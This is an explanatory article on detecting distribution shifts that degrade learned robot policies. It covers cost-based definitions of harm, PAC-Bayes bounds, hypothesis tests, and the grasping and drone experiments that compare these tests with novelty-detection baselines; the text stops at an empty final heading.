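# Detecting distribution shifts that degrade a robot policy's performance

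## What makes a change in a robot's surroundings matter to its task?

Many robots now choose their actions with a policy learned from data. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the robot's observations (camera images, depth readings, sometimes a written instruction) and returns an action. Sooner or later, it will run in conditions that differ from those it learned in. The lighting may change, a mug may have a different shape, or a fan may blow across a drone's flight path. Engineers call this a distribution shift, and many researchers have worked on detecting it. But many shifts do no harm, and a robot that stops for every one is of little use. A smaller group of researchers is therefore looking for detectors that react only when a shift makes the policy perform worse.

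Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) define the problem precisely in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. The environment is everything outside the robot that affects its task, such as a cluttered room, gusts of wind or the object it must grasp. An episode is one attempt at the task, ending in success, failure or a time limit. Each episode is given a cost between 0 and 1. For a robot arm, the cost might be 0 if it lifts the object and 1 if it does not. For a drone, it might rise as the drone passes closer to an obstacle. Farid and colleagues assume that the robot can measure the cost itself after the episode, for instance with a depth sensor.

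A policy's cost in a single environment depends heavily on which environment it is. Expected cost is more stable because it averages the policy's cost over a distribution of environments, weighted by how often each occurs. If cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, expected cost is the failure rate. The policy learned in environments drawn from the training distribution, D, and the robot now operates in environments drawn from the deployment distribution, D′. Engineers can't observe either distribution directly. They have a finite sample from each, and the sample from D′ is often very small.

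### Novelty and harm

An ordinary novelty detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. Some measure the input's distance to the training examples, some estimate its probability under a model of those examples, and some use the confidence of the network's output. None of these calculations includes how well the robot performs its task, so the score cannot separate changes that matter to the task from those that do not.

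Farid and colleagues show the effect with a simulated drone that picks one of several recorded manoeuvres to avoid obstacles. They placed four obstacles at random positions, which lowered the policy's expected cost by only 0.02 from its training value. Two standard detectors based on the network's output scores still flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test batches.

A change can also degrade a policy's performance without being visible in its camera images. In the same group's hardware trials, the drone performed worse when a fan produced wind of up to about 5 metres per second, although wind does not show up in the depth image that the policy uses. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares more kinds of change across seven vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Adding a visible distracting object to the scene reduced the models'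 success rate to 78% of normal on average, while delaying their actions, which does not change the first image the robot sees, reduced it to 48%.

### Defining a shift by its cost

Write C(π, D) for the expected cost of policy π over the distribution D. Farid and colleagues count the deployment distribution as shifted when

C(π, D′) > C(π, D),

and as unshifted when C(π, D′) is equal or lower. If the policy performs equally well under any colour of light, then new lighting is no shift at all in this sense. An easier obstacle course is no shift either.

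Taken literally, the inequality has an awkward feature: one extra failure in a million episodes is enough to satisfy it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, add a tolerance. They work with prediction models in general rather than robots, but the condition carries over directly. A shift is harmful only if

C(π, D′) > C(π, D) + ε,

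where the user fixes ε in advance, and anything smaller is benign. They also give a relative version, in which the limit is (1 + ε) times the training cost, and an absolute one, such as accuracy below 80%. The choice matters most for a policy that rarely fails. Suppose it fails in 2% of training episodes. An absolute tolerance of five percentage points lets failures more than triple, to 7%, before the change counts as harmful. A relative tolerance of 50% draws the line at 3%.

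Not every definition of "shift" requires a drop in performance. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) define a shift as any change in the process that generates the robot's experience: its starting states, observations, executed actions, how the world responds, or the rewards. By this definition, a repainted wall is a shift even if the policy works as well as before. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, and the terms "harmful shift" and "harmless shift" resolve it well enough.

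A practical drawback of the cost-based definition is that an episode's cost is known only after the episode has run, so the robot may have to fail a few times before a detector that applies the definition directly can flag a shift. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest detection from predicted costs as future work.

### The same change, different verdicts

Whether a change is harmful depends on the policy π, which appears on both sides of the inequality. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released policies on simulated manipulation tasks, first unaltered and then with controlled changes. Two of them, π0.5 and FastWAM, each succeeded in about 96.5% of the unaltered episodes. With new backgrounds, π0.5 still succeeded in 95.8%, but FastWAM succeeded in only 66.6%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the new backgrounds are therefore harmful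 to FastWAM but not to π0.5.

Which policy is more robust also depends on the change. GR00T-N1.7, a third policy in the comparison, succeeded 93.7% of the time with new backgrounds but only 38.4% when the robot's own appearance or body changed, compared with 72.0% for FastWAM under the latter change. Wibowo and colleagues report a similar split in a driving simulator. Under mild changes of weather and light, a policy trained with the method CURL lost about 61% of its return (its total reward), while one trained with SVEA did slightly better than in training. These percentages are approximate because the training scores were read off published curves, but the gap between the policies is too wide for small errors to matter. All these comparisons come from simulation, but they are enough to rule out a universal list of dangerous changes that a detector could use for every policy.

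Whether a change counts as harmful depends just as much on how the cost is defined. In the drone experiments of Farid and colleagues, the cost of an episode is max(0, 1 − d/r), where d is the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle and r is the distance below which the engineer considers the drone too close. They tried values of r from 100 to 1,000 millimetres. Suppose a drone always passed obstacles at 400 millimetres in training and now passes them at 250. If r is 100, the cost stays at 0 and the change counts as harmless, but if r is 500, the cost of the same flights rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

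Measuring performance by success rate involves the same kind of choice, though it is easy to miss. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy on long simulated household tasks and found that a moderate camera rotation and a light blur each lowered its success rate by 18.8 points. Of the episodes that the change turned from success to failure, 19% failed before completing the first stage under the rotated camera, compared with 36% under blur. Scoring each episode as 0 or 1 rates the two changes as equally bad, but giving credit for finished stages would probably rate the blur as worse.

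### What an average can hide

Expected cost is an average, so it can stay the same even when the costs of particular kinds of episodes change. Suppose a hypothetical warehouse robot fails to pick an item in 200 of 1,000 episodes, or 20%. It fails in 20 of the 100 episodes with glassware bins and 180 of the 900 with other bins. A new supplier then delivers slipperier glass and sturdier cardboard boxes.

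| | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 glassware bins | 20 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| 900 other bins | 180 (20%) | 160 (17.8%) |
| All 1,000 bins | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

If failures double in 10% of environments but expected cost stays the same, there is no shift under Farid and colleagues' definition, and a detector is correct not to raise an alarm. The change may still matter to people affected by those failures, such as the owner of glassware that the robot breaks.

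One remedy is to replace the average with another summary. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) lets the definition use a quantile of the error, such as the level that only the worst 5% of cases exceed. When the cost is graded, like the drone's, this can show that the worst cases are getting worse. It doesn't help with the warehouse robot, because its costs are all 0 or 1 and one fifth of them are 1 both before and after the change, so every quantile stays the same. The operator has to track glassware separately, which requires thinking of glassware beforehand and collecting enough glassware episodes.

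*RoboCasa-Shift* contains measured cases of such cancellation. Wang and colleagues matched every altered episode with an unaltered one that shared its starting state and random seed, which lets them write the net drop in success as

(successes that became failures − failures that became successes) / number of pairs.

Rotating the external camera by at most two degrees flipped eight outcomes over 80 pairs, four in each direction, so the net change was zero. The flips alone are weak evidence of hidden harm, since an episode on the edge between success and failure may flip under any small disturbance. The differences between tasks are more informative. When the experimenters displaced the robot's base by the largest amount, success fell by an average of 26 percentage points over four tasks. It fell by 55 points for rinsing a sink and by 5 for soaking a pan, with 20 pairs for each of these two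 tasks.

A good average in the laboratory can also hide a weakness at one task that matters later, when the mix of tasks changes. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that learns ten tasks by optimizing its average performance, and sacrifices sweeping because dishwashing brings larger gains. In an invented example, the robot fails 55% of the time at sweeping and 5% of the time at each of the other nine tasks, so its average failure rate is 10% when all tasks are equally frequent. In a home where half the requests are for sweeping, that rate triples to 30%, even though only the frequency of the requests has changed.

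### Three questions that sound alike

Much confusion in this field comes from mixing up three questions. The first is whether the distribution has become worse for the policy, which requires comparing average performance before and after the change and usually takes several episodes to answer. The second is whether the current episode will fail, and the answer is most useful while there is still time to intervene. The third is whether a single observation is unusual, which doesn't depend on whether the robot succeeds or fails.

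A robot can succeed despite a change in its surroundings and fail without one. When Wang, Rao and colleagues changed the camera viewpoint, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.5% to 70.6%. Most episodes still succeeded, so an alarm on every episode would usually have been wrong as a prediction of failure. In the unaltered household tasks of *RoboCasa-Shift*, about one episode in four failed with no shift. *EqC* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for such failures: an object slips, something blocks the view, or small control errors build up. Its labels for training and testing a failure detector therefore depend on the outcome of the task, not on how strange the scene looked. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) also distinguishes an odd but harmless observation from a familiar one that comes just before a failure.

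A detector built for the third question can do badly on the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that, under camera changes, the novelty scores logpZO and RND-OE flagged 99% and 100% of failing episodes, but also 68% and 78% of successful ones.

Sinha and colleagues explain why an unusual input, or even a mistake about it, often does no harm. They argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot, not the accuracy of one learned part. In their example of a delivery drone, a vision module feeds a prediction module, which feeds a planner, which feeds the flight controller. Suppose the vision module fails to recognise a distant bird and a tree directly ahead, neither of which it saw in training. Both failures are the same kind of vision error, but only the second is likely to cause a crash, because only the tree is relevant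 to what the drone does next.

Timing matters as well. At high speed, missing an obstacle in one image can make a collision unavoidable. At low speed the drone gets more chances to see the obstacle, so the risk depends on whether its errors are sporadic or persistent. If it misses an obstacle in one image out of ten, independently each time, and crashes only after five misses in a row, the chance of a crash in any given run of five images is one in 100,000. But if the drone learned from daytime images and now flies at night, its errors are not independent, because the same darkness affects all five images. Sinha and colleagues stress that conditions persist through an episode in this way, which is why an error rate from shuffled test images can be a poor guide to the risk of a flight.

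The same reasoning seems to apply within policies that map images directly to actions, although they have no separate vision module to inspect. The six policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* averaged 95.4% success under changed lighting and 58.3% under changed camera viewpoints. Wang, Rao and colleagues suggest that lighting alters only appearance, while moving the camera alters the relation between the image and the positions the arm must reach. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the pattern that a change hurts performance when it disturbs something the action depends on.

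### Tests, false alarms and misses

We can use a hypothesis test to decide from a few episodes whether a distribution has become worse. The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that expected cost is no higher than in training, and rejects it only if the observed costs would be very surprising if it were true. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes the tolerance in the null hypothesis, which is that the average cost so far has never exceeded the normal cost by more than ε.

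The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of performance at least as poor as that observed. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of training episodes and then in four of its first ten episodes in a new building. If its failure rate were still 10%, it would fail four or more times in ten episodes about 1.3% of the time. It would fail two or more times about 26% of the time, so two failures would be no reason for alarm. The p-value of 1.3% is calculated by assuming that the building is harmless, so it is not the probability that the building is harmless. That probability also depends on how common harmful buildings are, which the p-value does not measure.

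Before looking at the data, the user picks a significance level, often 5%, and the test raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. An alarm about a harmless shift is a false alarm, or type-I error, and the significance level caps how often that happens. Failing to raise an alarm about a harmful shift is a miss. In the example, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm only if the robot fails in at least four of ten episodes. If the true failure rate in the new building is 30%, three times the old one, the robot will fail that often only about 35% of the time, so the test misses the change in roughly 65% of cases. Running more episodes would reduce the misses, but the robot would also fail more times along the way. Farid and colleagues therefore let their detectors return "unknown" when the evidence supports neither verdict, so that users don't mistake the absence of an alarm for proof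 of safety.

The arithmetic above also assumes that the 10% training failure rate is exact. A real robot has only a finite set of training environments for estimating that rate, so Farid and colleagues instead use a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on expected cost that holds with a chosen high probability.

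## How can a guaranteed bound on a policy's cost be turned into a detector?

Training can produce both a policy and a PAC-Bayes bound on its cost. If the robot's average cost in a new place is well above that bound, either the robot has had very bad luck or the place is worse for it than the training environments were. *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, a 2021 conference paper by Farid, Veer and Majumdar, uses this reasoning to build two statistical tests. The longer 2025 journal version by Farid and colleagues adds a way to conclude that conditions have not become worse.

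### Why the training average is not enough

Suppose a robot arm fails on 10 of the 500 mugs it trained on, or 2%. Its failure rate on other mugs from the same distribution is probably higher, because training selected the policy for doing well on those 500. If the engineer had fixed the policy before picking the mugs, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the error. For n independent costs between 0 and 1 with expected value μ, it states that

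P(average cost ≥ μ + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²),

and the same limit applies to an average that falls below μ by t or more. For n = 500, the right-hand side equals 1% when t is 0.068, so the engineer could be 99% confident that the true failure rate was below 8.8%.

The inequality doesn't cover a policy that training has fitted to the same 500 mugs. PAC-Bayes theory adds an allowance for this fitting, calculated from two probability distributions over policies. The engineer chooses the prior, P₀, before looking at the training environments. Training then produces the posterior, P, which gives more weight to policies that did well.

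The mug-grasping robot of Farid and colleagues is an example. It builds on *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020), in which Ren, Veer and Majumdar first trained a network on 300 grasps that a person had demonstrated in simulation. The network takes a depth image and ten extra numbers as input. Different values of the ten numbers produce different grasps, so each setting of them is a policy. The prior is a standard normal distribution over these numbers. Policies drawn from the prior grasped mugs anywhere along the rim and succeeded 83.3% of the time. Ren and colleagues then used 500 new environments to adjust only the means and spreads of the ten numbers. Policies drawn from the resulting posterior grasped mugs at roughly one position and succeeded 98.4% of the time.

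The bound that Farid and colleagues use applies to one policy π drawn at random from the posterior. Let m be the number of training environments, C_train the policy's average cost in them, and δ an error probability that the engineer chooses. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

C(π, D) ≤ U, where U = C_train + √R and R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m.

The term D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

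D₂(P‖P₀) = ln E[(P(π)/P₀(π))²],

where E is the average over policies drawn from the prior. Imagine a prior that gives equal weight to 1,000 policies. If training changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the posterior divides its weight equally among 100 of them, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3, and if it settles on a single one, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. For the mug policy, moving the mean of each of the ten numbers by one standard deviation would give a divergence of 10.

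Training minimises the sum of the training cost and √R, so the posterior moves away from the prior only where this lowers the training cost by more than it raises √R. The prior must not depend on the m environments, though it may depend on other data. For their drone, Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated obstacle courses and the posterior on another 10,000. They also apply the theorem to 1 minus the cost, which gives a lower limit L = C_train − √R that holds with the same probability.

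### A guarantee for one policy

Traditional PAC-Bayes bounds, including the one in Ren and colleagues' paper, limit the average cost of policies drawn from the posterior. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two policies, one that fails 5% of the time and one that fails 15%. A bound of 10% is correct for the average, but a robot that drew the worse policy would exceed it even in the training distribution, and a detector would eventually raise an alarm although the distribution hadn't changed.

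The bound above avoids this problem. Bounds of this kind are usually called "derandomized", and this one comes from *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021). The proof applies Markov's inequality twice, once to the random draw of the policy and once to the random draw of the training data. By this inequality, a non-negative quantity has at most a δ/2 chance of reaching 2/δ times its average. With a divergence of order 2, the factor from the policy draw is squared, so the formula contains (δ/2)³.

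This step loosens the bound only slightly when data are plentiful. Viallard and colleagues calculate that, with 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it adds a term of only about 0.002 to their bound. With 500 mugs and δ = 0.01, the same term is 0.023, and the smallest possible allowance √R rises from 0.092 to 0.140. They also discuss an older single-policy bound that depends less strongly on δ, but they found it harder to optimise because its divergence term depends on the one policy drawn and so varies a lot between draws.

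The guarantee requires the training procedure to always return the same posterior for the same data, so Farid and colleagues fix the random seed. They then draw one policy and keep it. An engineer who drew twenty policies and kept the best would have to divide δ by 20 to preserve the guarantee.

A traditional bound could be used for detection if the robot drew a fresh policy from the posterior before each episode, as Ren and colleagues' navigation robot does. Its costs would then be independent samples whose expected value is the posterior's average cost, so the tests described below would work. Farid and colleagues argue that traditional bounds can't be used for detection because estimating this average would require running many policies in the new environments, but that seems too strong. The derandomized bound becomes necessary when the robot keeps the same policy from one episode to the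 next.

### How tight the bound is

For the mug policy, Farid and colleagues report U = 0.1 with m = 500 and δ = 0.01. The formula above can't give a value that low. Its logarithm is 19.7, so U would be √(19.7/1000), or 0.14, even if the policy never failed in training and the posterior was identical to the prior.

Their appendix offers two ways to reach a lower value. The proof first arrives at a tighter inequality,

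kl(C_train ‖ C(π, D)) ≤ [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / m,

where kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far apart two failure rates are. Pinsker's inequality then turns this into the simpler formula, but loosens it, especially when costs are close to 0. Solving the tighter inequality numerically allows values of U as low as 0.039. The appendix also mentions a "quadratic version", which allows values down to about 0.079.

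Either method could have given 0.1, and the paper does not state which one did, but the numerical solution is more likely. Farid and colleagues extended the code of Ren and colleagues, who report a bound of 0.070 with the same number of training environments and the same δ. That bound is also lower than the simple form of Ren and colleagues' theorem permits (0.092), and they explain that they tightened it by inverting the kl function.

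The detector cannot confirm a rise in cost that stays below U, so the gap between U and the policy's true training cost limits what it can find. In the conference version, Farid and colleagues report U = 0.222 for the drone. In the appendix of the longer version, they estimate the drone's true cost at about 0.149, using 50,000 additional simulated courses. If both figures describe the same policy, as they seem to, its cost could rise by almost half without exceeding the bound.

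More training data narrows the gap between the guaranteed and measured success rates. In Ren and colleagues' harder box-pushing task, the guaranteed rate was 10.9 percentage points below the measured one with 500 training environments, 7.3 points below with 1,000 and 5.4 points below with 2,000. Four times the data halved the gap, as expected from the m in the denominator of R. A better prior can also tighten the bound. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) used a generative model alongside the same 500 mugs and lowered the bound from 0.070 to 0.054.

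When engineers can simulate as many environments as they like, Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and gives a tighter bound than any of these methods. It applies directly to the 50,000 additional courses because they were not used in training. It gives a 99% upper limit of 0.156 for the drone, compared with 0.222 from the PAC-Bayes bound. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when environments are hard to obtain, because the same data can both train the policy and support the guarantee.

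### Two tests from one inequality

After training, the policy stays fixed. It runs for n episodes in environments drawn independently from the deployment distribution D′, and its average cost over them is C_new. Because the policy isn't adjusted to these episodes, Hoeffding's inequality applies to C_new without a correction for fitting.

Under the null hypothesis of the p-value test, C(π, D′) ≤ C(π, D). If the bound holds too, then C(π, D′) ≤ U. Let τ be the amount by which C_new exceeds U. Another n episodes from D′ could only cost as much as C_new if their average exceeded its own expected value by at least τ. Therefore

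p-value ≤ exp(−2nτ²).

If C_new is no higher than U, τ is set to 0 and the upper bound on the p-value, exp(−2nτ²), is 1, which provides no evidence of a harmful shift. Otherwise, the test raises an alarm when this bound is at most the significance level α. The exact p-value cannot be computed because D and D′ are unknown, but the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ_O, where δ_O is the error probability chosen for U.

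The interval test estimates how much worse the new distribution is. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the new expected cost can lie below the observed average. With probability at least 1 − δ′_O,

C(π, D′) ≥ C_new − γ, where γ = √(ln(1/δ′_O) / 2n).

Since C(π, D) is at most U, it follows that

C(π, D′) − C(π, D) ≥ C_new − γ − U.

Either limit may be wrong, so their error probabilities add up, and the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ_O − δ′_O. The test raises an alarm when the right-hand side is positive. Its value is then a lower bound on the rise in expected cost, a bound the p-value test does not provide.

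Both tests compare exp(−2nτ²) with a threshold, which is α in the p-value test and δ′_O in the interval test. For the interval test, this follows because C_new − γ − U is positive exactly when exp(−2nτ²) is below δ′_O. With α = 5% and δ_O = 1%, the overall false alarm rate of the p-value test can reach 6%, because α does not include the chance that U is wrong. To keep the total at 5% in the interval test, an engineer has to set δ′_O to 4%, which makes it slightly less sensitive than the p-value test.

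An average cost above U is not enough to justify an alarm. When Ren and colleagues moved their easier box-pushing task from simulation to a real arm, the guaranteed success rate was 88.8%, but the arm succeeded in only 80% of one set of 15 trials. They suspected that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics caused the gap. They may be right, but with n = 15 and τ = 0.088, the upper bound on the p-value is 0.79, so these trials alone provide little evidence of a shift.

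### How many failures an alarm takes

The mug policy has U = 0.1. With δ_O = 0.01, δ′_O = 0.04 and α = 0.05, a failure in the first episode gives τ = 0.9 and exp(−2 × 0.81) ≈ 0.20, so neither test raises an alarm. A single failure could not raise an alarm at this level even for a policy with U = 0, because the exponential would still be 0.14.

If the robot fails in both of its first two episodes, the limit falls to exp(−4 × 0.81) = 0.039. This is below both 5% and 4%, so both tests raise an alarm. The interval test guarantees a rise in expected cost of at least 1 − 0.897 − 0.1 = 0.003, which is tiny compared with the observed rise because two episodes give only a rough estimate of an average. With the printed formula, where U is 0.14 at best, the same two failures give a limit of 5.2%, and neither test raises an alarm.

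Five failures in ten episodes give a p-value of exp(−20 × 0.16) = 0.041, so the p-value test raises an alarm. The interval test does not, because 0.5 − 0.401 − 0.1 = −0.001, which is slightly below zero.

Small rises in cost take far more episodes to confirm, because n grows with the inverse square of τ. The table shows how many episodes each test needs if the observed average cost equals the value in the left column.

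| Average cost in new episodes | Episodes, p-value test | Episodes, interval test | Total cost by the p-value alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 41 | 11.4 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 161 | 30 |
| 0.15 | 600 | 644 | 90 |

Confirming a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 thus takes about 150 episodes and 30 failures. That estimate is optimistic because, if the true failure rate is 20%, the observed rate will be below 20% about half the time. The robot needs about 245 episodes for an 80% chance of an alarm. With a tighter bound of U = 0.054, an observed average of 0.2 would be enough after 71 episodes.

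Much of the wait comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1. When each cost is exactly 0 or 1, the binomial distribution gives exact probabilities. At a true failure rate of 10%, the probability of five or more failures in ten episodes is 0.16%, about 25 times smaller than the upper bound of 4.1% from Hoeffding's inequality. Under the binomial calculation, eight failures in 40 episodes would be enough to confirm a failure rate above 10% at the 5% level. Farid and colleagues need the general inequality for graded costs like the drone's, but they could have used the binomial calculation for grasping.

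The detector uses only costs that the robot has already incurred, so a robot that either grasps a mug or doesn't must fail at least twice before an alarm, whichever inequality we choose. The drone, with U = 0.222, would need three flights at the maximum cost of 1, which a flight reaches only if the drone touches an obstacle.

A graded cost allows some warning before a crash. In the conference version, the cost starts to rise when the drone comes within 300 millimetres of an obstacle. If the drone's closest pass on every flight were 120 millimetres, each flight would have a cost of 0.6, and the p-value test would raise an alarm after eleven flights, even with no collisions. However, the engineer has to decide in advance to include near misses in the cost, and the drone still has to fly in the new conditions to produce them.

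### Shifted, not shifted or unknown

The tests so far can only support the conclusion that conditions have become worse. To support the opposite conclusion, the longer version reverses the null hypothesis, which is now that the new distribution is worse than training. An average cost well below L, the lower limit on the training cost, is evidence against this hypothesis. The error probabilities α_W, δ_W and δ′_W play the same roles as before, and γ_W is calculated from δ′_W.

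| Verdict | p-value test | Interval test |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | exp(−2nτ²) ≤ α | C_new − γ − U > 0 |
| Not shifted | C_new < L and exp(−2n(L − C_new)²) ≤ α_W | L − C_new − γ_W ≥ 0 |
| Unknown | neither condition holds | neither condition holds |

Since L is never higher than U, the average cost cannot be above U and below L at once, so a test never returns both "shifted" and "not shifted".

The verdict "not shifted" is hard to reach. With ten episodes and α_W = 5%, it requires L to be at least 0.39 even if all ten episodes have zero cost. Only a policy that did rather badly in training can meet this requirement. For the mug policy, the formula as printed gives an L below zero, so no number of successes would produce the verdict.

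If a robot's surroundings haven't changed, its average cost settles at its true training cost, which is normally above L, so the verdict stays "unknown" however many episodes it runs. The detector can return "not shifted" only in places that are easier than training by some margin. A tolerance like the one in Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition of harm would make the verdict more useful. If the engineer accepts a rise in cost of up to 0.1, L + 0.1 replaces L in the conditions, and the mug policy could be declared "not shifted" after about 150 episodes without a failure.

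### What the error rates guarantee

For the interval test, the engineer can choose δ_O + δ′_O, the maximum probability of an alarm when the new conditions are harmless. In the conference version, Farid and colleagues correctly describe the false alarm rate as the rate at which the detector misclassifies data from the training distribution.

According to Remark 1 in the longer version, when the detector returns "shifted", the probability that conditions are harmless is at most δ_O + δ′_O. This doesn't follow from a bound on the probability of returning "shifted" when conditions are harmless, because the reverse probability also depends on how common harmful conditions are.

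Suppose a company tests its robots at 1,000 sites, of which 20 are harmful. The detector flags 60% of the harmful sites, and its false alarm rate is the full 5% that the guarantee permits. It flags 12 harmful sites and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 80% of its alarms are false. If 500 of the sites were harmful, it would flag 300 of them and 25 harmless ones, and 7.7% of its alarms would be false, still above the 5% in the remark.

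In practice, the alarms would probably be more trustworthy than this because the tests are so conservative. With U = 0.1, the interval test needs at least six failures in ten episodes to raise an alarm, and a robot with a true failure rate of 10% has only a 0.015% chance of failing that often. Across 980 harmless sites, that is well under one false alarm on average. But this low rate results from every cost being 0 or 1, and the guarantee itself only limits the false alarm rate to 5%.

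Part of that 5% is also shared between sites. If the company uses the same policy everywhere, U is either correct for all sites or wrong for all of them. There is at most a 1% chance that it is wrong, in which case false alarms may be frequent at every site. Otherwise, the false alarm rate is at most 4% at each site.

Farid and colleagues guarantee a limit on the false negative rate, but they count an error only when the detector returns "not shifted" in harmful conditions, not when it returns "unknown". A detector that always returned "unknown" would have false alarm and false negative rates of zero. If we count every harmful shift without an alarm as a miss, the miss rate has no guaranteed limit. For example, if the mug policy's failure rate rises to 30%, the p-value test has about an 85% chance of raising no alarm after ten episodes.

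### Scoring the episodes

All of this requires the robot to measure its own cost after each episode. Farid and colleagues consider this a fairly mild assumption, since a camera or force sensor, for example, can show whether an arm is holding an object.

A mug grasp counts as a success only if the arm lifts the mug by 10 centimetres and the palm of the gripper doesn't touch it, so a camera that only detects whether the mug was lifted can't confirm success. The drone's depth sensor covers 120 degrees, and a nearby obstacle outside that angle does not add to the cost. In the hardware flights, a computer generated the depth images from motion-capture measurements of the obstacles' positions, so those flights don't show how well a sensor on the drone would have measured the cost.

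Scoring errors weaken the detector. If a sensor misses three failures in ten, a true failure rate of 14% is measured as about 10%. The errors may also become more common in the conditions that the detector should catch. Dust that hides an obstacle from the policy can also hide it from the sensor that scores the flight.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent episodes. Ten attempts at the same awkward bowl are not ten independent draws from D′. If all ten fail, they show that the robot can't grasp this bowl, but not that difficult objects have become more common. Similarly, ten flights on one windy afternoon measure performance that afternoon more than performance over the season.

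Finally, the engineer must fix the number of episodes in advance. If the robot repeats the test after every episode and stops at the first alarm, it has many chances to raise a false one, so its false alarm rate can exceed the chosen limit. Farid and colleagues leave the case where environments arrive one at a time to future work.

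## Did the bound-based detector catch harmful changes and ignore harmless ones?

Farid and colleagues tried both tests on a grasping arm and a drone, first in simulation and then on hardware. The tests almost never raised an alarm about a harmless change. They caught the changes that hurt the policy most, but often failed to confirm moderate harm.

### Mugs on a wider table, and bowls

During the arm's training, each mug stood somewhere in a square 10 centimetres wide. Farid and colleagues widened the square in steps of 10 centimetres, up to 60, and drew 20 test sets of ten mugs at each width. The policy failed more often as the mugs spread out, and the evidence of a shift grew with the failure rate. In simulation, the detector began raising alarms at a width of 40 centimetres.

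They then ran the same policy on a real arm with ten real mugs. They stopped at 50 centimetres because the overhead camera could not see the whole of the widest square. The tests raised an alarm only at 50 centimetres. The arm must have failed with at least six of the ten mugs there for the interval test to raise an alarm. At 40 centimetres it could have failed with four, a failure rate four times the bound, without triggering either test.

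Replacing the mugs with bowls triggered alarms much faster, after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm. Neither test raised an alarm for mugs in their training positions. An alarm this early requires nearly every attempt to fail, so the speed reflects how badly a policy trained on mugs grasps bowls. The three-bowl figure comes from a single sequence of ten bowls on the real arm, so another sequence might have taken a few more or fewer.

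The hardware count doesn't quite fit the published bound. If U is exactly 0.1, two failures in a row trigger both tests, so a first alarm at the third bowl is impossible. Rounding may explain the difference, because the interval test would need a third failure if U were just above 0.103.

### Obstacle fields of varied difficulty

Each of the drone's training fields contains nine cylinders scattered over an area 7 metres wide and 2.5 metres deep, with at least one gap wide enough to fly through. Farid and colleagues made easier and harder fields by changing the number of cylinders and the size of the gaps. For each level of difficulty, they simulated 2,000 test sets of ten fields each. They also estimated the policy's expected cost at each level to determine which changes were harmful.

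With permitted error rates of 5%, neither test labeled better conditions as worse or worse conditions as better in these trials. Both returned "unknown" for most test sets when the expected cost was close to its training value, and gave definite results only as the difference grew.

Farid and colleagues also compared the interval test's lower bound on the rise in cost with the actual rise, using hundreds of thousands of simulated test sets. At a confidence level of 90%, the bound held more than 90% of the time. But they kept the same policy and U throughout, so the check covers only the chance of misleading test episodes. Checking how often training produces a wrong U would have required repeating the training many times.

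### Four obstacles and two baselines

Farid and colleagues' main comparison used two novelty detectors from image classification. A classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The first detector, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), uses the largest probability as a measure of familiarity, so a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. The second, MaxLogit, uses the largest logit instead. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) for classifiers with many labels, because the number of labels affects the probabilities but not the logits.

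Both methods can be applied to the drone because its policy scores a fixed list of recorded manoeuvres, just as a classifier scores labels. Farid and colleagues set each baseline's threshold to flag 5% of the training environments and averaged the scores over the ten fields in a test set.

Both versions of the paper report results for the four-obstacle fields, where expected cost fell by 0.02, but they use different values of r, the distance within which an obstacle adds to the drone's cost.

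| Share of four-obstacle test sets flagged | Conference version, r = 300 mm | Longer version, r = 500 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 95.7% | 100% |
| MaxLogit | 50.9% | 98.6% |
| Cost-based tests | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The baselines also flagged fields that were much easier than the training fields, with an expected cost 0.3 lower. MaxLogit's rate nearly doubled between the two versions, although the reported change in cost was the same. This is likely because Farid and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of r, and both baselines depend entirely on the policy's scores.

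### How much the comparison proves

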